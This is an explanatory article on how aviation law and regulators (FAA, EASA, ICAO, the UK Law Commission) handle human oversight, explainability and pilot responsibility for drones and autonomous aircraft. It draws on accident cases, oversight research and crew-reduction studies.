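# Human oversight and explainability requirements for autonomous aircraft, and the limits they set

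## What do autonomy, human oversight and explainability mean in aviation?

Autonomous aircraft can fly all or part of a journey without a person controlling them. They include small delivery drones, pilotless cargo planes and air taxis, which are small, mostly electric aircraft that carry a few passengers over short distances. Aviation authorities decide how much of a flight to leave to the machine, and they often demand human oversight and explainability. Human oversight means that a named person monitors the system and has the information, authority and time to intervene. Explainability is the ability to give a particular person understandable and relevant reasons for a system's output.

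The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety standards for US aviation and manages access to US airspace. Its EU counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), drafts aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft designs. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international standards that its member states base their own rules on.

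### One delivery flight

Amazon's MK30 drone delivers parcels from sites that each serve an area of about 175 square miles. The customer first confirms a delivery spot in a front yard, backyard or driveway that Amazon treats as eligible. Before take-off, software builds a detailed model of the area and plans paths around known buildings, bridges and power lines, and human operators run pre-flight checks.

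The drone then climbs vertically like a helicopter and flies forward like an aeroplane. Fixed automation, which is software in which engineers have written the response to each input, normally holds a drone's height or keeps it on a planned path. If the drone turns left at the wrong moment, an engineer can in principle trace the turn to a particular instruction.

Before releasing the package, the drone descends to about 13 feet and, according to Chain Store Age, checks that it has the right place and package and that no people, pets or cars are in the way. Engineers cannot list in advance every shape a dog might make in a camera image, so they train a system on examples instead. Amazon uses trained algorithms for the MK30's perception system, alongside redundant navigation and control and a system that monitors the drone's health. In supervised learning, the most common method, engineers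 start with images labelled with the right answer. An algorithm measures how far the model's answers are from the labels and adjusts the model's internal parameters to shrink the gap. The release decision probably combines a trained part, which estimates whether the yard is clear, with a fixed rule that turns that estimate into a drop or a refusal.

So the decision that matters most to someone standing in the yard depends on the trained part. This is awkward for regulators because conventional assurance breaks each requirement into smaller ones until every piece of software has a precise specification to meet. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, warned that such specifications may not fully describe how a trained system behaves, since its behaviour also depends on the data and the learning process.

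### Automatic and autonomous flight

Most drone flights that people call "autonomous" in everyday speech probably do not meet the European legal definition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the EU's main set of operating rules for drones, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". A remote pilot is a person who controls an aircraft from outside it. If that person can still call the drone back, the flight is automatic rather than autonomous, however advanced the software is.

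Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) uses the same definition but adds an exception. Under its official guidance, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, a drone that loses its control link and flies home by a pre-programmed procedure is not operating autonomously. The definition would otherwise seem to cover this case, since a pilot without a link cannot intervene. Without the exception, every hobby drone with a return-home function would become an autonomous aircraft whenever its radio failed.

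EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), a short answer for the public, instead defines autonomy by what the drone can handle. An autonomous drone uses artificial intelligence to handle unforeseen emergencies without a pilot, while an automatic drone flies a predetermined route and needs a pilot to take over when something unexpected happens. This definition and the legal test can classify the same drone differently. Under the legal test, a drone with a trained perception system and a supervisor who can stop it is automatic, while a crude drone that nobody can control in flight is autonomous, even though it could handle almost nothing unexpected.

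Whether a flight counts as autonomous affects which EU categories it can fall under. According to EASA, autonomous flight is not allowed in the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation, because that category has no way to verify the technical requirements thoroughly enough. It is possible in the "specific" category, where the authority considers the risks of the particular operation, and in the "certified" category, which covers the highest risks.

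### What the human does

Even when a person can intervene, that person's role varies. In the parcel drop example, the drone might send its camera image to a remote pilot and wait for approval before releasing the parcel. Or it might release the parcel as soon as its software detects that the yard is clear, while a supervisor watches and can cancel. Or the staff might set only the parcel and the address, and learn the result afterwards. Engineers often call these three arrangements human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop.

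If the supervisor is distracted and does nothing, an aircraft that needs approval to drop a parcel keeps it on board, while one that is only monitored drops it. Monitoring therefore counts as oversight only if the supervisor can notice a problem, understand it and act before the drop, which may be a few seconds away.

EASA similarly argues in its 2026 conference paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants the human to have a workable role, with training, clear responsibility, alerts, a means of override and a way to recover, and it asks authorities to check whether that role is realistic when things go wrong. An override button can be useless if people trust the system too much or too little.

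One flight can mix these arrangements. A person might approve the drop but only monitor the cruise, while software alone handles a last-second swerve. EASA's classification of AI systems uses a similar scale, from assistance to a human up to "advanced automation". At that level, the human may be remote or absent, according to draft guidance that EASA (2026) released for comment in June.

### Flying out of sight

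Aviation rules developed around a pilot on board who looks out of the window, sees other aircraft and keeps clear of them. The FAA's first drone operating rules, known as Part 107, took effect in 2016 and moved the pilot to the ground. Remote pilots had to keep the drone within visual line of sight so that they could still see and avoid other traffic, according to the FAA's *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025). Beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) means flight where no person watches the aircraft directly. Most delivery businesses need it because a drone that has to stay in view of its pilot cannot serve much of a town.

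Flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) does not make a drone autonomous. A remote pilot can steer a drone over a video link from many miles away and intervene at any point in the flight. A drone could also be flying in plain view with nobody able to intervene.

In BVLOS flight, the pilot can't directly see other traffic, so detect-and-avoid equipment and procedures take over the job of spotting and avoiding it. The system has to find other aircraft, work out whether their paths conflict with its own, and, if they do, either manoeuvre or tell someone to. An aircraft is easiest to find when it broadcasts its position, usually through a transmitter called ADS-B Out. If it has no transmitter, a camera, radar or other sensor has to detect it. Transmitters also sometimes fall short of their specified performance, and the FAA expects detect-and-avoid standards to allow for that. A data service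 on the ground can do some of the work by supplying the positions of other traffic or instructions for avoiding it.

Any such system works only within limits. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers have designed it to work and shown that it does. For the MK30's check of the yard, the domain might specify light levels, rain, height above the ground and the kinds of obstacle the system must recognise. (In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA uses this term only for the trained component and uses "operational domain" for the whole system.) The limits matter more for trained software than for software that follows fixed rules. A model trained on images of summer lawns may do well on lawns it has never seen, but nobody knows what it will do over snow until someone tests it there.

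### Approving the aircraft, the operator and the people

A flight can need three kinds of approval, covering the aircraft's design, the operator and the personnel. Conventional crewed aircraft in the US generally need either type certification, in which the FAA finds that a design meets its safety standards, or a special airworthiness certificate. The operator, which is the organisation that runs the flights, may also need approval, often because it carries goods for payment. The FAA also issues certificates to individual personnel, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

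Under Part 107, a small drone can do commercial work without an airworthiness certificate, and its pilot takes a written test but no flying test. The FAA explains that drone designs varied too much for a uniform flying test and that there were too few examiners to run one. A company that wants to go beyond Part 107 must apply for operational approval and typically needs exemptions from rules written for conventional aircraft, including those on pilot certificates and air carriage.

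The FAA calls the principle behind this a safety continuum, in which requirements become more rigorous as an aircraft and its operation pose more risk to the public. Small drones are at the low end because they carry nobody and weigh far less than crewed aircraft, though one that falls on a street can still hurt people. A proposed US rule for BVLOS flight, Part 108, would rearrange the three approvals, but it was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

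### One in a billion

Engineers decide how reliable a system must be by first asking how bad its failure would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large "transport category" aeroplanes, sets out five classes of failure and a tolerable probability for each. It is guidance on one accepted way to comply with the regulation, and its probabilities are orders of magnitude.

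| Class of failure | Typical effect | Tolerable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million or less |
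| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 1 in a billion or less |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of one in 10 million for all system-related catastrophes together. Checking that total directly proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and shared the allowance out equally:

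10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. A single condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.09 times in the life of that fleet, and a hundred such conditions would together produce about nine catastrophes. The FAA says explicitly that the figures are not goals for accident rates, and it judges from service experience that designs made this way have been acceptably safe.

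Nobody can demonstrate such a number by test flying, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. For comparison, Amazon reports 1,070 flight hours in the MK30's test programme, though the MK30 does not have to meet the standard for large aeroplanes. Engineers argue from the design instead. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is about one in 10 billion. This argument depends heavily on the channels being independent, and two copies of the same trained model processing the same image would not qualify. Under a separate rule with very narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

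A manufacturer's safety assessment may also count on the crew to deal with a failure, provided that the action takes no exceptional skill or strength and does not jeopardise the crew's other safety tasks. The FAA wants the assessment to consider what information the crew receives, how complicated the action is and how long pilots take to respond. Without a pilot on board, the manufacturer must either show that a remote supervisor can deal with the failure, judged by the same criteria, or make the aircraft reliable enough without human intervention.

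### Explanations for users, investigators and certifiers

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give a human "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. An explanation that suits one person can be useless to another, for example after a delivery drone drops a parcel on a parked car.

During the flight, the supervisor needed a short message early enough to act on, perhaps a warning that the system had low confidence about an object near the driveway. EASA calls this operational explainability, which is meant to help users anticipate and understand what the system does. Details of the model's inner workings would have distracted the supervisor. The information also has to be reliable, so a clear message that gave the wrong cause would fail.

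Safety investigators have weeks rather than seconds to work out what happened. They need records of the camera images, the perception system's outputs, the software version, and what the supervisor saw and when. EASA wants AI systems to record data for investigations and for continuous safety monitoring. Good records can establish the sequence of events without showing why the model classified a car as an empty driveway.

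A certifier has to judge the drone before it enters service, and so needs evidence of how it will perform on future flights. Some of this evidence may explain how the model works, for example by exposing a bias in the training data. Much of it concerns performance, showing that the data represent the conditions the drone will meet and that the model can handle images it has not seen before. This planned evidence, from data to testing, is AI assurance, which EASA lists separately from explainability. A drone can be explainable without being fully assured, for example if it shows its supervisor a clear message on every flight but its maker has no evidence of how it performs over snow.

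## Why does aviation law expect a human to be in command?

Most flight rules assign duties to the pilot in command, such as answering a controller or responding to an engine failure. This person has final legal authority over the flight and responsibility for it. Good evidence about a drone's software does not determine who has these duties. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, observed in *Aviation autonomy* (2024) that the rules are based on the assumption that a human is aboard the aircraft.

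### Permission to fly without a pilot

Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, deals with "pilotless aircraft". The idea came from a 1929 amendment to an earlier treaty. An aircraft that can fly without a pilot may do so over a country only with that country's special authorisation, and each state must make sure that such flights do not endanger civil aircraft. CANSO, an association of air traffic service providers, suggested in *Still going strong* (2019) that the article was probably about missiles rather than drones.

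In Article 8, "pilotless" means that no pilot is on board, according to a working paper on ICAO's website. The article therefore covers both a cargo plane with a remote pilot and one that nobody can control, and it does not require a human in command. A state can permit either aircraft on its own terms. For a delivery drone that never crosses a border, those terms are the country's own drone rules.

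The expectation of a human in command comes from the rules of the air. Under Article 12, states must adopt such rules, keep them as close as possible to ICAO's and prosecute people who break them. ICAO's version, in Annex 2 to the Convention, makes the pilot in command responsible for following the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not". An airline captain who switches on the autopilot therefore remains fully responsible, which is probably one reason lawyers never had to rethink the role during decades of cockpit automation.

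### ICAO's standards for remotely piloted aircraft

ICAO has so far kept the role of pilot but let the pilot work from the ground. It expected to amend all of the Convention's 19 annexes for remotely piloted aircraft except the one on units of measurement, according to *Developing a global framework for unmanned aviation*, an article on ICAO's news site, Uniting Aviation.

Part IV of Annex 6 contains the newest operating standards. An organisation that flies remotely piloted aircraft internationally must obtain a dedicated operator certificate, as Uniting Aviation explained in *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. Part IV became effective in July 2024 and applicable on 26 November 2026, giving states more than two years to adapt their own rules.

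Part IV of ICAO's *Annex 6* covers only remotely piloted systems certified under Annex 8, the airworthiness annex. The standards support flights in controlled airspace and at controlled aerodromes, where aircraft must follow controllers' instructions, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV*. Amendments to Annex 8 with the same start date cover the certification of remotely piloted aeroplanes and helicopters and their pilots' control stations. Freight News quoted the president of ICAO's Council as saying that countries could use them to certify aircraft for international cargo and aerial work, but that passenger flights would have to wait for future standards.

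In practice, Part IV leaves out autonomous aircraft. ICAO's description of it does not expressly exclude them, but an aircraft with no remote pilot can hardly comply with standards for remotely piloted ones. An autonomous aircraft would still need special authorisation under Article 8, which ICAO applies to all unmanned aircraft. International law does not ban an autonomous cargo plane, but its operator would have to persuade each country on the route separately to authorise it, without an agreed operating standard to cite.

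### What US rules ask of a pilot

The central US rule is *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). It makes the pilot directly responsible for the flight and gives that person "final authority" over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in Part 91, the general flight rules, as far as the emergency demands, but must explain this in writing if the FAA asks. When weather permits, § 91.113 requires each person operating an aircraft to watch for and avoid other aircraft.

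Part 91 mostly does not apply to small drones that fly under Part 107, according to the eCFR. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Part 107* (2025) gives their remote pilots the same final authority and the same freedom in an emergency. The pilot must also have "the ability to direct" the drone so that it complies with the rules, so nobody may deliberately launch a Part 107 drone that will not accept commands after launch. The drone must give way to all other aircraft. The pilot must be able to see it with unaided eyes throughout the flight, even if a visual observer is the one watching it. Nobody may act as remote pilot in command or visual observer for more than one drone at a time.

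The FAA can waive some of these duties if it finds that a flight would be safe under the waiver's conditions. The table is based on the official lists of waivable rules, as reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.205 List of regulations subject to waiver* for Part 107 and on the reference site CustomsMobile for Part 91.

| Duty | US rule | Can the FAA waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final authority over the flight | 91.3 and 107.19 | No |
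| Holding a remote pilot certificate | 107.12 | No |
| Seeing and avoiding other aircraft | 91.113 | Yes |
| Keeping the drone in sight | 107.31 | Yes, but not for carrying other people's property for pay |
| Giving way to other aircraft | 107.37(a) | Yes |
| Not flying close enough to create a collision hazard | 107.37(b) | No |
| One drone per person | 107.35 | Yes |

The FAA could therefore use a waiver to let one pilot fly 20 drones out of sight, but not to remove the pilot. Companies treat the limit of one drone per pilot as a default that can be waived. According to Rupprecht Law, ALPA, a pilots' union, strongly supported the limit when the FAA consulted on the rule, while the Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, did not object but noted that the FAA could waive it. The FAA publishes sample safety justifications from successful waiver applications, including some for flying several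 drones at once.

Part 107 excludes air carriers, and a waiver cannot allow an aircraft to fly out of sight while carrying other people's property for pay. A parcel delivery company that operates as an air carrier therefore falls under Part 91, which gives the pilot final authority, and relies on exemptions, a separate procedure from waivers. The proposed Part 108 would instead move responsibility from the pilot to the operator and change some right-of-way rules.

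### Where European law allows autonomous operation

EU law defines an autonomous operation as one in which no remote pilot can intervene, so someone or something else has to carry out the pilot's duties. The open category rules out autonomous operations by requiring the operator to designate a remote pilot for every flight. In the specific category, the European Commission's regulation lets the operator either designate a remote pilot or, for an autonomous operation, make sure that the pilot's tasks are "properly allocated" in every phase of the flight.

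Before take-off, those tasks include checking the drone, its surroundings and any airspace restrictions. In flight, they include avoiding collisions with crewed aircraft, stopping the flight if it may endanger people or property, and keeping away from emergency responders unless they give permission.

The operator also needs authorisation. It submits a risk assessment with a target level of safety equivalent to that of crewed aviation, and the national authority decides whether the proposed precautions are good enough. The drone's design must ensure that a possible failure will not take it outside its planned airspace or kill anyone. For some routine flights, an operator can skip this process by declaring that it will follow a standard scenario. The scenario for drones kept in sight over a controlled area does not help autonomous flight, since it requires a remote pilot who can keep control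 and flies only one drone at a time. Organisations with a strong safety management system can obtain a certificate that lets them authorise their own flights, but only within terms the authority sets.

Flights that carry people or pass over crowds belong in the certified category. The aircraft and the operator both need certificates, and the remote pilot needs a licence "where applicable", wording that could allow a flight without one. That possibility is still largely theoretical. Britain kept the EU regulation when it left the EU, and the Law Commission's final report, *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), found that the legal framework contained no operating requirements for autonomous flights in this category.

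The Law Commission also saw a problem in the specific category, where an operator cannot sensibly allocate collision avoidance to an employee who has no way to steer the drone. It recommended requiring the operator to use a drone that can itself avoid collisions, respect airspace limits and follow the operator's procedures, which would need a change in the law. This would replace a duty to act with a duty to choose adequate equipment, and an operator could fulfil it only with good evidence about the drone's design.

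### Talking to air traffic control

Air traffic controllers need someone to answer them and follow their instructions. Under the rules of the air that Britain inherited from the EU, pilots are expected to speak to controllers in standard phrases and to understand hand signals. Pilots who fly by instruments in cloud also depend heavily on controllers to keep them apart from other traffic.

Suppose a company staffs a control room to take calls from air traffic control, and a controller asks for a cargo drone to turn left to make way for an air ambulance. If the person who answers can turn the drone, that person is a remote pilot under the European definition, and the flight is not autonomous. Otherwise, the person cannot carry out the controller's request.

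Making the company responsible therefore solves this problem only if the aircraft can receive and follow instructions by itself, perhaps over a data link. In its final report, the Law Commission described proposals for digital coordination and automated separation, but concluded that nobody could implement them until the technical foundations were proven and available. The case for a human is much weaker in uncontrolled airspace, where many small drones fly and pilots have no general duty to be in contact with a controller.

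### Breaking the rules in an emergency

Annex 2 lets a pilot in command depart from the rules when this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". For example, under the guidance for a sudden loss of cabin pressure, the pilot should stay on the assigned route during the emergency descent, but may navigate as seems appropriate if staying on it would endanger the aircraft. In 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds, and the crew landed on the Hudson River rather than trying to reach a runway.

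The Law Commission thought that programming this kind of discretion could be "extraordinarily difficult". Some rules are easy to program, such as a minimum height or the requirement that two aircraft meeting head-on each turn right. But an aircraft must also give way to one known to be having trouble manoeuvring, and software needs some way to detect this. Programmers would also have to foresee the situations an aircraft might meet and decide in advance when breaking a rule is justified.

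A company cannot make such decisions in the few seconds available, even if it has agreed to accept liability for them. It can only plan ahead, and it cannot plan for every emergency. The Law Commission recommended that operators of remotely piloted air taxis be required to have procedures for reasonably foreseeable emergencies but not for unforeseeable ones, as Unmanned Airspace reported. However, a pilot's judgement should matter most in unforeseeable emergencies.

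This argument has less force for a small drone with nobody on board. In the European standard scenario mentioned above, the remote pilot must end the flight if the drone seems likely to leave its permitted airspace. Software could follow that instruction too. If it ended a flight unnecessarily and nobody was underneath, the company might lose only a drone. An air taxi carries passengers, so it would need something closer to the judgement of the Hudson crew.

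### Who pays and who faces prosecution

Victims can get compensation without a named pilot. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an air carrier is liable for a passenger's death or injury even if it was not at fault, and UK law makes aircraft owners liable in a similar way for damage on the ground. The Law Commission expected both systems to work for remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft. It was less confident about claims against manufacturers whose products use AI, and had begun a wider review of product liability in 2025.

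Punishment is harder, because states have promised to prosecute people who break the rules of the air, and a court cannot imprison a company. Still, according to the law firm Weightmans, operators already face criminal liability under British air navigation law, and the Law Commission's earlier proposals would have kept that liability in place. Naming a pilot doesn't always make responsibility clear either. Speciale and Venhuizen pointed out in *The Pilot in Command and the FARs* that US regulations often don't specify who is in command when more than one pilot is in the cockpit.

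The Law Commission concluded that the pilot's responsibilities should broadly shift to the operator when nobody can intervene. One organisation would then be legally responsible for safety and could delegate the practical work. The Law Commission also recommended requiring flight data recorders on autonomous drones and air taxis, which would help investigators when there is no pilot to interview.

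A company's responsibility can also be tied to a named person. An operator that applies for European authorisation in the specific category must name its accountable manager, unless the operator is an individual. Regulators can therefore hold a named person accountable even when no human can steer the aircraft, although a pilot often has both accountability and control.

A pilot's final authority protects a flight from commercial pressure. A pilot in command can refuse to take off in bad weather even if the delay costs the employer money. If the company holds all the authority, that decision may fall to someone whose manager wants the flight to go ahead. The European certificate for operators that authorise their own flights partly replaces this protection by requiring holders to have an independent function that monitors compliance and reports problems to the accountable manager.

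### Blame without control

Keeping a named human in command can also be unfair to that person. Imagine a supervisor who watches 20 delivery drones and has a stop button for each. One drone heads for a playground, and the warning appears four seconds before impact. The supervisor needs six seconds to find the drone on the screen and work out what is wrong. It is easy to blame the supervisor for the crash because they had a stop button, even though they had too little time to use it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human in this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision.

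The Law Commission's recommendations are open to this objection. The Commission wants to keep a definition under which anyone able to intervene is a remote pilot, even if they do so only in exceptional cases. On commercial transport flights, it would give that person the responsibilities of an aircraft's commander. It also opposes a fixed legal limit on the number of aircraft per pilot, arguing that the figure could be arbitrary and hold back innovation. Some of the organisations it consulted envisaged a separate role of "flight supervisor", but it decided that this role would be hard to distinguish from a remote pilot's.

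The broad definition makes it less likely that no one is responsible for an accident, because every flight has either a remote pilot or an operator that has taken over the pilot's duties. But it only requires that the person can change the aircraft's course, not that they have the information or spare attention to know that they should.

Holding only the operating company responsible would avoid making the supervisor a scapegoat, but it would also excuse a supervisor who saw the warning in time and ignored it. It is probably better to judge the company first. European operators in the specific category must already use control interfaces that minimise the risk of pilot error and do not cause unreasonable fatigue. An investigator could ask whether the company gave the supervisor a job that a competent person could do, and only then whether the supervisor did it badly.

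If the UK government lets aircraft switch between autonomous and remotely piloted flight, the Law Commission wants rules that state who is responsible before, during and after the switch. Without them, a supervisor who took over a failing drone one second before it crashed might legally become its pilot and be blamed for the crash.

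## Does having a pilot make automated flight safer?

Pilots probably make today's airliners safer, partly because manufacturers design them on the assumption that a crew will deal with whatever the automation can't. But pilots also crash aircraft that have nothing wrong with them. FAA slides from 2013 listed pilot error as a primary factor in 66% to 75% of accidents. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, NASA, 2019) cites a figure of up to 80% for human error, which can include mistakes by people other than pilots.

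Uber, then planning a network of air taxis, cited pilot error as a reason to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible. Holbrook and colleagues objected that this reasoning left out the accidents that people prevent.

### Accidents that did not happen

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous fault develops on 1,000 flights and that crews land 990 of them safely. Pilots also cause 40 crashes on flights with no fault. Investigators would count 50 accidents and correctly attribute 80% of them to pilot error. An airline that removed its pilots would avoid those 40 crashes, but its automation would have to land more than 950 of the 1,000 faulty flights safely, without a pilot's help, to have fewer than 50 accidents.

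The share of accidents that pilots cause therefore can't settle whether pilots make flying safer. The answer also depends on the 990 successful landings, which barely appear in accident records.

Holbrook and colleagues compared this gap with a problem from the Second World War, when Allied planners wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Accident investigators have the opposite sample, since they study the flights that failed and rarely those that crews saved. Pilots seldom report these saves because they regard coping with routine trouble as part of the job.

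### What crews do on ordinary flights

Trained observers on ordinary flights can fill the gap by recording what goes wrong and how the crew responds. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group of FAA officials, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, used audits of this kind from 9,155 flights worldwide. The group also reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 reports that pilots and controllers filed about their own experiences.

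Malfunctions posed a threat on 20% of the ordinary flights, and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered into the flight computer. The group concluded that pilots frequently reduce risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so.

Malfunctions also featured in more than half of the major incidents but in only 15% of the accidents, as one would expect if crews usually cope with broken equipment. However, 15% of 26 is only about four accidents, and the group warned that its selection did not show how common each problem was in accidents generally.

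The US pilots' union ALPA, whose representative had co-chaired the group, later turned the 20% figure into a much larger one. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) combined it with worldwide jet data from 2007 to 2016, when there were about 629,000 successful flights for every accident. On that basis, pilots intervened more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed. The sum works if human error contributes to 80% of accidents:

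629,000 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 157,000.

This treats every malfunction as a danger that a pilot averted, though many would probably have been harmless anyway. If one malfunction in 1,000 would have caused an accident without a pilot, crews prevented about 157 accidents for each one involving human error. At one in a million, they prevented fewer than one. The true fraction can't be calculated from the audits because every audited flight had a crew. It would be smaller for an aircraft designed to fly without pilots, since its manufacturer would have automated many of the remedies.

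More recent work has not replaced the 20% figure, which Holbrook and colleagues repeated in 2019. They also discussed a newer analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% fully kept to the heights and route of the published arrival procedure. Some of the other crews may have been avoiding storms, but the flight tracks don't show why they deviated. In recordings from individual flights, the NASA team also found crews taking precautions, such as resetting the speed to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet.

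Software could probably make many of these adjustments too. The case for a pilot is stronger when something happens that the designers did not foresee and no checklist covers. Interviewees told the 2013 group they worried that unforeseen failures were becoming more common because aircraft systems had become so interconnected that manufacturers struggled to test every combination.

### Bainbridge's argument

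In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the hardest work. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring automation. Even a motivated person can pay close attention for only about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. If the designers gave a decision to a computer because it could weigh more information than a person, or weigh it faster, the operator can't check that decision in real time.

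Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without practice. It also requires current knowledge of what the system is doing, which people build mostly by controlling it themselves. Better automation fails less often, so the operator gets less practice, and the remaining failures are likely to be unusual. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

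The accidents that the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reviewed fit this argument fairly well. Investigators identified manual flying errors in over 60% of them. In more than half, the pilots were "out of the control loop" and unprepared to take over, and in about a quarter they trusted the automation too much. But these figures include no comparison with safe flights, and pilots on many of those may have been just as detached.

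Some evidence comes from ordinary flights. When an aircraft is not properly lined up or is at the wrong speed shortly before landing, the crew can abandon the landing and climb away, which is called a go-around. Crews in the audits did this in only 3% of such cases, and in 98% of those go-arounds they exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Pilots and instructors told the group that go-arounds were very challenging, so lack of practice may not be the whole explanation.

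Almost every organisation the group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few could give direct evidence because airlines usually didn't measure those skills. The group still said automation had contributed greatly to safety. If Bainbridge is right, better automation can make flying safer overall while making the pilot a less dependable backup.

### Two crews with false readings

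Air France Flight 447 is a clear example of a failed handover. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break, and the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night and without reliable speed readings.

One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the aeroplane climbed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Less than three minutes later, the aeroplane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

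France's accident investigation bureau found that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings. This is close to what Bainbridge predicted. The accident is also evidence against relying on a pilot, because the speed readings returned within about a minute, and a simple automatic rule that held pitch and engine thrust steady would probably have kept the aircraft flying until then.

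In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 had the reverse problem after leaving Perth, because its automation kept using false readings. A software error allowed the flight computer and autopilot to use data from an accelerometer that had already failed, according to the Australian investigation cited by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group. The aeroplane pitched up and lost speed until the stall warning went off. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, and the crew returned safely to Perth. The aircraft's manuals had no specific instructions for such an event.

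A pilot can protect against this kind of fault by independently checking the computer, but only if the pilot can work out which readings to believe. The Malaysia Airlines crew managed this, but the Air France crew did not. Two cases are too few to show which outcome is more common, and it is sometimes hard to separate the crew's contribution to a save from the automation's. The working group noted that automatic protection against raising the nose too far had helped the crew in the 2009 Hudson River landing.

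### One pilot awake during the cruise

Flight 447 carried three pilots, so two were in the cockpit while the captain rested. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone on long flights while the other sleeps, which would mean airlines need fewer pilots on board. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations. EU rules currently require two pilots on all commercial turbojets and on other commercial aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats.

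EASA commissioned research into whether having one pilot fly while the other rests could be as safe as normal operations. The resulting *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compared the two arrangements in situations such as a wrong altitude, an engine failure, a fire and a hijacking. It drew on earlier studies, interviews with industry, a large survey of European pilots, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. In the concept tested, one pilot was away from the controls for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and receive a briefing.

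| Hazard | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| The pilot becomes incapacitated | In an earlier simulation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. No single instrument could detect every form of it. |
| Fatigue | In one experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. |
| Grogginess after waking | It can last up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery badly. |
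| No second pilot to check decisions | During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the error only after the other pilot returned. |
| Toilet breaks | Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, less than the period tested. |

A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave especially little time, because at 35,000 feet people can typically act for only 15 to 30 seconds afterwards. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask, and the researchers were unsure that this was feasible.

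Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest period as they did in normal operations. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, and the experiment had few participants. Pilots flying alone also rated their workload as comfortable, although they were bored.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for one-pilot cruise, which is a weaker claim than saying it is dangerous. Manufacturers had told the researchers that their aircraft would monitor the pilot's condition, but had not said how the systems worked or how well they performed, so the researchers could not count them as a safety benefit.

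The study also compares one pilot with two, so it can't show whether an aircraft is safer with a pilot than without one. Most of the hazards in the table arise because people get ill, get tired or need the toilet. An aircraft designed to fly with nobody on board would not have these problems, though it would need some other way to catch bad decisions.

### What EASA and the industry did next

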